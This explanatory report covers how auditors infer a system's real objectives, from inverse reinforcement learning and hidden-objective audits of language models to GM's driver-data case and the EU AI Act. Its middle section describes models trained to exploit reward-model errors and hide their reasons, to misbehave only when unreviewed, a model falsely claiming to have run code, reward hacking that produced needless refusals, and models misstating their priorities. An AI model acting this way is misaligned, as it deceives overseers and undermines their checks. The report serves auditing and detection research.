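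When the ambiguity remains, the auditor can report all the rewards that fit the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a recent shift in research towards learning this whole set instead of picking one member. The reward is then partially identified, meaning the data support some conclusions about it but not others. In the moderation example, b is about 0.98 in every reward in the set, while a can take any value as long as c compensates. The auditor can therefore report that engagement protects harmful posts from removal, but not that harm leads to removal.

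An auditor can also assign probabilities to the rewards in a set. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) starts with a broad distribution over possible weights and updates it with each batch of evidence, using the same log-odds formula as the moderation example. Fewer rewards remain plausible as the distribution narrows; if it widens, the batches may conflict or the model may be wrong. The auditor still has to check that the data caused any narrowing. If the records contain nothing that could separate a from c, the distribution will reflect the auditor's initial guess about how to divide the total between them. A narrow distribution also can't rule out a biased planner that the model left out.

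### Use on real protective systems

None of these studies applies IRL to a deployed system that detects fatigue, flags fraud or moderates content. Ziebart and colleagues studied drivers, and Krishnamurthy's main example is radar. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) illustrate the method with the speed and safety preferences of drivers merging onto a freeway. Bou and colleagues came closest to auditing an AI system, but they studied language models that they had trained themselves towards a known reward.

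Economists have more experience applying the method to real decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine or whether to accept a job offer. Kang mentions another use, studying how doctors weigh the risks and benefits of treatment. A fraud investigator deciding whether to freeze an account faces a similar problem, so there is no obvious technical reason the method couldn't work there.

The data are probably a bigger obstacle. An auditor would need to know what the system knew at each step, which actions were available, what it did, and what happened next, including when it did nothing. Companies rarely give outsiders records this complete. If each decision has little effect on later ones, the auditor doesn't need full inverse reinforcement learning. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, fits the same model used in the moderation example. The method that Björkegren and colleagues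 applied to PROGRESA uses the same exponential form for rankings.

Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the inferred rewards and perhaps combining it with other data. For protective systems, full IRL is most likely to be worth the effort when waiting is a strategy, as when a fraud team watches an account for a week before freezing it.

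## What have audits of language models for hidden objectives found?

To test auditors, researchers train a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to pursue an objective they choose. They give the model to auditors who haven't been told the objective and count how often the auditors find it. The auditors' conclusions can therefore be checked against a known answer, unlike a conclusion that a bank's fraud team puts the bank's money first. Researchers can also copy the model, retrain it and examine its internal workings, which nobody can do with a fraud team.

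### Anthropic's auditing game

The AI company Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model.

The objective came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of chatbot training. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives, so a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that get high scores. The score is a proxy metric for what people want. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 through fictional documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

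Claude also exploited errors outside the 47. The researchers had held these back as a test, just as Ziebart and colleagues kept some taxi trips out of their fitting. Only the belief that reward models score them highly connects chocolate in an omelette with the other behaviours, so the researchers could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores. They also trained the model never to admit its reasons.

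The four teams had different degrees of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the model's odd behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other behaviours it produced. Three teams correctly blamed reward-model errors and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team, the only one without the training data, failed.

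The winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the reward-model errors. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

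When the researchers later searched the training documents for text similar to the same sentence, they found the incriminating documents just as easily, so this result did not show that examining the model's internals was necessary. The autoencoder was more useful when they started from an odd behaviour, such as Claude adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the documents for similar text turned up only recipes, but some of the features active while Claude wrote the recipe related to reward-model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers confirmed that the features caused Claude to add the chocolate, which records of behaviour alone could not have shown.

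Auditors also got clues from talking to the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the start of its answer to look like private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Anthropic acknowledges that four teams are too few to rank the methods. The teams also knew there was something to look for. A real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. If Claude had learned the objective purely from rewards, there would have been no documents about it to find.

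### Success rates on a larger benchmark

Later work replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which makes it practical to run thousands of audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in all. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

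The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examine the target's internals were less effective overall, and one meant to push the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

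Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also had the more effective training against confessing. Nobody trains a system on a written description of an unintended objective, so the weaker results are probably the better guide to real audits.

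Detection rates also varied by behaviour. Using only chat, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

Ten guesses is a generous allowance. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden objective in a model without one. These false positives are the error that matters most for a company accused of using safety as a pretext.

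### Detecting a behaviour by trying to teach it

A newer technique compares suspect models with models that lack the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it. They train a model on obvious examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its parameters change. Any model learns the behaviour if too many parameters can change, and no model learns it if too few can.

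Researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. Ten standard methods of tricking a model into revealing hidden behaviour, with 100 attempts each, failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. When the researchers retrained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its partner in all five pairs.

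The technique also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were derived from, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model opposed to AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The seven were relatively easy cases because Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly.

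The researchers then tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made one of Alibaba's Qwen models claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change 10% or less of the parameters, the model learned to make the false claims far more readily than it learned the other two behaviours. At 5%, its score for false claims was 64% of its score after full retraining, while its score for the other two was zero.

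An auditor using this technique must already suspect a particular behaviour, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the technique with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Inferring the reward behind a model's answers

These audits find behaviours, but an auditor still has to work out the priorities behind them. Three groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to this problem. Each compares a model's answers before and after training and looks for a reward that explains the change.

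Bou and colleagues tested their Alignment Auditor on small language models that they had trained to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The method infers a reward by comparing, for each prompt, a continuation from before the training with one from after, on the assumption that the second is usually better. The inferred reward ranked the pairs correctly about 75% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second task, helpfulness, its accuracy was about 73%.

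They also checked the inferred reward by retraining the original model on it, which should reproduce the audited model's behaviour if the reward is right. The reward inferred from the first of five batches of data failed this check badly. The retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", a clear case of metric drift. With the rewards from later batches, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. An auditor who checked only how accurately the reward ranked the pairs would have missed the problem, because the reward from the first batch did as well as the reward from all five (76.0% against 75.2%).

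Auditors can also use the method to find where its results shouldn't be trusted. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the inferred reward was more uncertain for an answer to an altered prompt than for an answer to a normal one in 86% to 88% of comparisons. The toxicity score distinguished the two little better than chance, at 55% to 58%.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, focuses on the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or can barely separate. It adds a second component to the reward that learns only from these pairs and has to separate them by a wider margin. A model retrained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward.

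Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter margin shrinks the set of possible rewards. But in the simplest version, where the reward is a weighted sum, any reward that met the old margin can meet the new one if all its weights grow by the same factor. Its priorities stay the same, so the proof doesn't rule out any set of priorities, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

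Those results are mixed. One version of the method uses the true toxicity labels to find its mistakes, while another uses its own uncertainty. An auditor without those labels could use only the second version. It classified 544 more of 10,000 held-out comments correctly than the standard method did, but its reward was further from the true one, with an error of 0.82 to 0.85 compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the standard methods. (Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest error, but their own table contradicts this.) A reward can therefore get better at sorting good text from bad while describing less accurately what the model was trained to value.

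The third method, from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted. It relies on a simple relationship. If training raised rewards without moving the model too far from its starting point, then

reward = β × ln(probability after ÷ probability before) + constant,

where β measures how strongly training held the model back and the constant depends only on the prompt. With β at 1, an answer that went from 1% to 4% of the model's responses has a reward 1.39 higher than an answer whose share stayed the same.

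Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues instead trained a network to pick out which of five answers came from the model after training. They tested it against five known reward models. The reconstructed rankings of answers correlated with the true rankings at 0.81 to 0.89. Models retrained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly as good as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of head-to-head comparisons.

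The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features and identified those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, these included stock refusals and hedging phrases. Penalising such features cut needless refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%, while proper refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The original training had evidently rewarded the model for sounding cautious even when this did not make it safer.

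However, Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the features, so the method can explain hacking only after someone has recognised it.

### Searching for objectives in plain language

An auditor may not know which objectives to look for, so Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use a language model to propose them. The model reads answers from successive stages of training, focusing on those whose rewards the current list of objectives explains worst, and describes possible new objectives in plain English. The program adds the one that most reduces the error in explaining the rewards, provided that other models can score it consistently and that it follows a steady trend during training. The result is a short list of weighted objectives.

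The researchers checked a list by training a new model on it and measuring how much of the true reward that model earned. The new models consistently earned more than 90%, both for rewards the researchers had built and for publicly available reward models.

They also examined a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One list of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to being more permissive about "illegal or unethical acts". Over 34 trials, the method found at least one undesirable objective in 20. A language model asked for a list in a single attempt found none. A fixed list of 15 objectives that people wrote in advance found at least one in 15 trials, and chance could easily explain the difference from the method's 20. A checklist may therefore do nearly as well if the people writing it think of the right items.

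A list can score highly on the 90% test without containing the real objectives. For example, if the reward model rewards only detail, a list that rewards length may still earn most of the true reward, because long answers tend to be detailed. People also struggled to connect the objectives with behaviour. When they were shown example answers that illustrated one objective, they picked it out of four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

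An outside auditor would have trouble using the method, because it needs the reward scores and saved copies of the model from throughout its training. In a small comparison, leaving out the intermediate copies reduced the share of trials that found a serious problem from three in four to one in four.

### Do models describe their own priorities correctly?

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models descriptions of patients and asked each model for the probability that the patient was ill. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The method needed no access to a model's training or internals.

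Researchers assumed that a model's decisions depend on the losses it assigns to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. It should rule illness out only when the chance is below 12.5% and diagnose it only when the chance is above 50%. An auditor who observes these two thresholds can calculate the loss the model assigns to deferring relative to each type of error.

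Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers gave an auditor only one equation for two unknown ratios. In Yamin and colleagues' audit, the option to defer gave a second. They also had the model's own probability for each case, although they had to trust that it matched the probability the model acted on. Adding random errors to these probabilities hardly changed the estimated costs.

Real choices are noisier than this, so the researchers fitted the costs with the same exponential formula as in the moderation example. They also asked each model what its costs were, for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs would have led to the decision the model made.

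| Model | Costs it reported for the task | Costs it reported for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The researchers used each model's decisions to estimate how heavily it weighed missed illnesses against false alarms. These fitted weights described every model's decisions better than its own account did, though only slightly for Llama. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted weights, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions. Some models also deferred in nearly every case of certain kinds, so their decisions are easy to match but reveal little about how they weigh the two errors.

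The implied costs also changed with the prompt. When the researchers put a probability into the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Their decisions also became more consistent, matching the newly fitted costs 85% to 100% of the time. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. The method therefore measures a model's priorities under a particular prompt.

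None of these diagnoses affected a patient. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to give choices a consequence by making 20 models carry out whichever of two tasks they picked. Other things being equal, the models would choose a question whose honest answer would be unwelcome over an ordinary one only about one time in seven. More capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer circular choices of the kind that Afriat's theorem rules out. It is unclear whether having to do a task is a burden to a language model in the way that paying is to a shopper, but the choices at least predict what the model will do.

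### What carries over to a fraud flag or a moderation system?

The success rates in these audits don't apply to other systems. Researchers planted one objective in each test model and trained many of the models to hide it, so the audits most resemble a search for pretext. A fraud-detection system that has drifted may have several objectives that nobody chose, and its owner may not know about them.

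Documents are probably useful in real audits too. They were decisive in Anthropic's auditing game, and internal records also provided the strongest evidence about Meta's scam ads and the American census question. An auditor who has to choose between data on another year of decisions and the emails about how the company set its threshold should usually choose the emails.

Comparing behaviour before and after a change should also transfer, at least when the system decides alone. A moderation company could run last year's classifier and this year's on the same posts, then use Beigi and colleagues' formula to find which kinds of post the update had favoured. The comparison would miss anything the two versions had in common, so it would not detect that a system had protected engaging posts from the start.

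Auditors can't retrain a fraud department to check an inferred objective, but they can borrow the logic of Bou and colleagues' check by asking what would happen if someone pursued that objective to the limit. For example, if the inferred objective is to recover as much money as possible per hour, and this implies that investigators should drop every difficult case, the objective is incomplete if investigators still pursue some of those cases. Auditors can also test their method on simulated records with a known objective before using it on real ones.

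Human involvement causes the most trouble for methods that need to know what the decision-maker believed, such as Yamin and colleagues'. Suppose fraud software puts the chance that a claim is fraudulent at 60%, and an investigator reads the file and clears the claim. If the investigator believed the software, the decision implies that a false accusation is at least 1.5 times as bad as a missed fraud. If something in the file lowered the investigator's estimate to 20%, the decision implies only that a false accusation is at least a quarter as bad. An auditor who has the software's score but not the investigator's estimate could mistake good judgement for leniency.

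Investigators could write down their own estimate before deciding, but they would remember it and might adjust their decision to fit. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by asking for its probability and its decision in separate conversations. Seeing the software's score may also change how investigators weigh the two errors, just as seeing a probability changed the models' apparent priorities.

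The models in Yamin and colleagues' study misdescribed their own priorities, even though nobody had trained them to conceal anything about the diagnoses. People and organisations may do the same, so if a company's stated priorities don't match its decisions, that is a reason to doubt its description but weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

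## How do regulators test a claimed safety purpose?

Regulators can often act against a company without establishing whether anyone there meant to deceive. In a US consumer protection case, they ask whether the company misled people about its system. Under the EU's AI Act, they ask what purpose the maker intends the system to serve. In a data protection case, they ask whether the company collected people's data for one purpose and used it for another. A system sold as a safety measure can pass one of these tests and fail another.

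### What General Motors told drivers

General Motors (GM) launched its connected car service, OnStar, in 1996 to put drivers in touch with a representative who could alert emergency services. In 2016 it began enrolling drivers in Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that recorded events such as hard braking and gave drivers feedback. GM told drivers the programme would help them drive more safely, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026).

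The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GM in January 2025 of selling drivers' data without their informed consent. The FTC's *Complaint* describes how car buyers signed up for Smart Driver at the dealership. One screen made them accept or decline Smart Driver together with unrelated alerts about matters such as low tyre pressure. GM told dealers to present Smart Driver as a notification that helped owners maintain their cars. Anyone who tried to decline OnStar altogether got a warning that they would lose automatic crash response.

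Enrolled drivers earned badges and "streaks" for good driving. Meanwhile, GM was selling two kinds of data.

| | Location feed | Smart Driver feed |
|---|---|---|
| What GM collected | Position every three seconds, with speed and heading | Hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 mph and seat belt use, with time and place |
| Source | About nine million vehicles | Drivers enrolled in Smart Driver |
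| Buyers | Wejo, a car data company, and later Jacobs, an engineering consultancy | Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers, as well as Wejo and Jacobs |
| Later uses | Transport planning, analysis of outdoor advertising, choosing sites for shops | Reports that insurers used to refuse cover or raise premiums |

The consumer reports typically covered six months of driving, and LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Many drivers discovered the reports only when an insurer turned them down or charged them more.

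The FTC charged GM with deception and unfairness. It charged deception because GM had told drivers that the data were for assessing their own driving and had not disclosed that it sold the data, a fact that would have mattered to them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh the harm. Neither charge required the FTC to prove why GM had created Smart Driver. A company that sincerely wanted safer drivers, and sold their data as an afterthought, could have broken the law in the same way.

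GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the settlement in January 2026. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM from giving driver data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get separate consent for each unrelated feature that uses such data, with some exceptions for safety and legal duties, and must not misrepresent why it collects the data. It must keep accounts of its revenue and profit from OnStar and from driver data, which could help a later investigator work out how much the data business mattered.

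Drivers received no money from the FTC's case, because a Supreme Court decision prevented the agency from seeking it. GM said the order's measures "go above and beyond existing law" and included steps it had already taken, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*.

In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a similar case brought by 36 state attorneys general. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the case covers nearly 10.3 million drivers, which works out to about $21 per driver. GM said that the agreement concerned "a product we ended in 2024" and that it reinforced the company's work on privacy. A lawsuit by Texas continues.

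### Was the driving feedback a pretext?

The most direct evidence of GM's purposes concerns the location feed. GM first collected location data from selected vehicles for internal use. By 2018, the FTC alleges, GM described external "data monetization" as the primary purpose in its own privacy assessments. GM later expanded the feed from about 500,000 vehicles to nine million because a contract with a buyer required it. The assessments are written evidence that the feed's purpose had changed, but they don't establish why GM created Smart Driver.

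Smart Driver does not appear to have drifted gradually into selling data, because GM agreed to supply Verisk with enrolled drivers' data in December 2016, the same year that enrolment began. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that the states also allege GM's contracts indicated that the brokers planned to sell the data to insurers. But GM could have planned from the start both to improve people's driving and to sell the data.

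The way GM enrolled people helps to distinguish the aim of safer driving from the aim of selling data. Dealership staff allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers, but this is weak evidence for either aim, because a company that wanted safer driving would also want many people to join. The combined consent screen is better evidence. It enrolled people who didn't know that Smart Driver existed, and they could hardly improve their driving in response to feedback they never looked at, but GM could still sell their data.

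GM's decision to end the programme is harder to interpret. GM stopped supplying data to Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and closed Smart Driver about three months later. It could have kept the feature and stopped only the sales, which may suggest that it didn't value the feedback for its own sake. But *The New York Times* had just exposed the sales, so GM may have closed Smart Driver to protect its reputation.

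GM reportedly made about $20 million from the two brokers, or roughly $2 for each of the 10.3 million drivers. That revenue doesn't establish Smart Driver's purpose either. An auditor would also need to know what the program cost to run and whether GM had expected to earn much more.

At least one problem began as an error. The states allege that GM mistakenly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled and that nobody was monitoring their driving. GM then removed them from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and the brokers and insurers kept the data it had already sold them.

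### Fatigue, boredom and burnout under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless their makers intend them for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025). Lawmakers doubted that such systems work reliably and worried about workers and students, who are in a weak position to object.

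A drowsiness camera does not need the safety exception, because the AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, not an emotion. Its preamble gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. By contrast, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mentions monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition. An employer may therefore use a camera that classifies drooping eyelids as fatigue, but probably not one that classifies them as boredom, even if the two cameras have identical hardware and nearly identical software.

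The ban also does not cover software that detects a visible movement, such as a yawn, unless the software uses the movement to infer an emotion. Under the guidelines, a developer cannot escape the ban by saying that its system detects an angry "attitude" rather than an emotion.

The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the exception does not cover emotion recognition that monitors general wellbeing, so systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain illegal. Otherwise an employer could justify almost any monitoring of mood, since an unhappy worker may be more likely to have an accident. But even a hospital that sincerely wanted to find burnt-out surgeons before they harmed a patient would have to use another method, such as confidential interviews or limits on shifts.

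The guidelines are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, notes that regulators have to assess each case individually, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

### Evidence against a safety label

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore has considerable control over the stated purpose, but it also leaves a written record. If the manual describes a fatigue detector but the sales brochure advertises a way to identify "disengaged" staff, the brochure is evidence against the purpose stated in the manual. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work also applies to employers who use a system, so a manual that describes only fatigue detection would not protect an employer who used the product to rate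 morale.

An auditor can also check the technical evidence. If the people who labelled the training videos rated how sleepy each driver looked, that supports the claim that the system detects fatigue, whereas ratings of how interested each driver looked contradict it. Dashboard categories such as "frustrated" would contradict it even more plainly.

The setting also matters. Unlike a tired lorry driver, a tired call-centre worker usually can't kill anyone, so an employer who installs fatigue cameras in a call centre needs to explain what accident they prevent. The Australian freight trial suggests that sending alerts to a manager is weaker evidence against a safety purpose.

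Other parts of the AI Act would make such checks easier, but lawmakers have postponed them. The Act classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as "high-risk", along with systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The second category could include a fatigue camera whose alerts go into performance reviews. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Employers will have to assign people to oversee the systems, keep logs and tell workers before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to these workplace systems. Until then, employers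 can lawfully use some systems without the records that would help an auditor test their claimed safety purpose.

### When data collected for one purpose serve another

Purpose limitation, a central principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the rule that an organisation should use personal data only for the purpose it gave when it collected them, or for a compatible one. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the circumstances in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. It doesn't have to do this if the person consents or a specific law allows the new use.

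Suppose the haulage company collects fatigue alerts to prevent crashes. Using them to fix rosters that leave drivers too little time to sleep is closely related to that purpose and will probably benefit the drivers. Using them to choose whom to dismiss is less closely related to it and has much worse consequences for the driver, so it would be harder to defend. Selling them to an insurer would be harder still. In each case, a regulator can compare the use with the stated purpose without asking whether the company planned that use when it bought the cameras.

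California used a similar rule against GM. The state alleges that GM collected driving and location data through OnStar, kept the data long after it needed them to run the service, and sold them to Verisk and LexisNexis (California Attorney General's Office, *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026). The brokers wanted the data for a product that would rate drivers for insurers. In May 2026, GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, subject to court approval, without admitting liability. The state called this its first case enforcing data minimisation, the related principle that companies should collect and keep no more data than their purpose requires.

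GM's sales of driving data did not raise insurance premiums in California, probably because state law bars insurers from using such data to set rates. California could still bring its case because the alleged violation was using the data for an unrelated purpose, regardless of what insurers later did with it.

This approach depends on a company stating its purpose precisely. If a company collects data "to improve our services", it can argue that almost any later use fits. The FTC's order is meant to prevent this by making GM publish a purpose and a deletion deadline for each type of driver data. Enforcement has also been rare. The law firm DLA Piper's *California’s GM settlement* (2026) describes data minimisation as one of the most often stated and least enforced principles in privacy law.

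### Keeping drowsiness data in the car

EU vehicle law goes further for the drowsiness and distraction warning systems that manufacturers must build into new vehicles. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires these systems to keep data in a closed loop and delete it immediately after processing, and it bars anyone from making the data available to third parties at any time. A manufacturer that follows the rule cannot build up a record of a driver's drowsiness for insurers or employers, whatever its motives. An inspector can test compliance by checking what the vehicle stores and transmits.

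The vehicle rule covers built-in warning systems, so it does not stop an employer from adding a separate camera that sends alerts to the office. The GDPR still applies to that camera. In the United States, the FTC's order against GM covers only vehicles for personal use and explicitly excludes company fleets, so it does not protect professional drivers, although their employers have more reason to monitor them.

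Deleting records of past warnings makes it harder for researchers to measure how often a system gives false alarms or whether drivers rest after a warning. The rule would also prevent companies from sending a built-in system's alerts to an operations centre, as the Australian freight company did with alerts from its cameras.

### The case for secondary uses

Using data beyond its original purpose can sometimes make people safer. If GM collects braking data to give drivers feedback, the same data might show that the brakes on one model are failing. The FTC's order lets GM use driver data without consent to investigate possible defects and carry out recalls. GM may also use the data for safety research, as long as it removes identifying details before sharing the data with outsiders. If GM needed new consent for each of these uses, it would lose the data of everyone who ignored the request,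 and it might take longer to find a dangerous fault.

Usage-based insurance, in which careful drivers can earn discounts by letting an insurer monitor them, is a more controversial example. Two trade associations, one for property insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop its five-year ban on GM sharing driver data with consumer reporting agencies. They argued that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that GM's misrepresentations justified the ban, and that drivers could still send data directly to their insurers through phone apps or devices in their cars. It did not address the burden on smaller insurers, which may find it harder to build such apps. After five years, GM may share the data with these agencies again if drivers consent.

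Usage-based insurance might also improve safety, because drivers who know that hard braking will raise their premiums have a reason to keep their distance from the car in front. But GM hid its sales of driving data from drivers, so it gave up most of the safety benefit that could have justified them.

### Proving intent or restricting data

Internal documents that can establish pretext are hard to obtain, and a cautious company may never write its reasons down. The FTC has legal powers to demand such documents, while journalists and academics depend on leaks or lawsuits. Even the FTC's complaint includes no document that gives GM's original reason for creating Smart Driver.

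Data flows are easier to check than motives because they leave technical traces. GM's system sent Smart Driver data to outside companies at the end of each trip. Someone who knew this and what GM had told drivers could have seen the contradiction without reading emails about GM's motives.

Limits on data flows do little, however, when an operator uses the right data for a system's stated purpose but weighs the consequences badly. Michigan's wage records and Meta's fraud scores both served the stated purpose of finding fraud, so purpose limitation would not address Michigan's penalties or Meta's threshold for a ban. Regulators need a different kind of rule for these cases, such as the American parity law behind the ALERT settlements.

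## How would an auditor test one system against rival objectives?

Investigators could judge ALERT by comparing it with United's treatment of medical care. An auditor without a ready comparison can make one by working out what the system would do under each objective its owner might have.

Suppose the invented haulage company has put its drowsiness cameras in 300 trucks. When a driver's eyes stay closed too long, the camera sounds an alarm in the cab and sends a severe alert to a supervisor at the depot. The supervisor can order a rest break, send another driver or let the truck continue. Some drivers suspect that the cameras have little to do with safety, and the company has agreed to an audit.

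### Three objectives and their predictions

The stated purpose is fewer crashes. One rival objective is more deliveries, since a company with cameras may find it easier to justify long shifts. Another is protection from liability, because after a crash the company can show a court that it warned the driver and that the driver was at fault.

A company with any of these objectives might buy the cameras and advertise them as a safety measure, so the auditor lists decisions that the company would make differently depending on its objective.

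| Decision | Fewer crashes | More deliveries | Protection from liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Changes when crash data justify it | Rises when alerts delay trucks | Low for alarms in the cab, high for alerts to the office |
| Rest break after a severe alert | About 80% of the time | About 20% | About 50%, but a written instruction to rest about 90% |
| Busy periods | Breaks stay as common, or managers accept fewer loads | Breaks become rarer | Breaks become rarer, but written instructions don't |
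| Data retention | Long enough to find dangerous rosters and routes | Years for delivery times, days for fatigue data | Long for footage that clears the company, as short as the law allows for the rest |
| Discipline | For covering the camera, never for stopping to rest | For arriving late, even after a rest | For ignoring a written instruction, mostly after a crash |

The liability column has a split threshold because an alarm in the cab makes the driver responsible for stopping, while an alert at the office is evidence that the company knew he was tired.

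The percentages are the auditor's estimates, and the auditor needs to give reasons for them. If the company's manual requires a break after every genuine severe alert, and about a fifth of alerts are false, a company that followed its manual would order breaks after about 80% of alerts. The 20% estimate might come from how often a truck makes a stop of that length anyway.

### Weighing ten alerts

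In a pilot, the auditor finds that three of ten severe alerts led to a rest break. Under the safety objective, the probability of a particular sequence of three breaks and seven refusals is 0.8³ × 0.2⁷, or about 0.0000066. Under the delivery objective, it is 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017. The records therefore favour the delivery objective by 256 to 1. The auditor can calculate this ratio more quickly by counting breaks and refusals. Each break favours the safety objective by a factor of four, and each refusal favours the delivery objective by the same factor, so four more refusals than breaks gives a ratio of 4⁴, or 256.

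This ratio measures how far the ten alerts should shift an auditor's opinion, not the probability that the company puts deliveries first. An auditor who had thought safety ten times as likely as delivery should now think delivery about 26 times as likely as safety. One who had started at 1,000 to 1 for safety should still favour it, by about 4 to 1.

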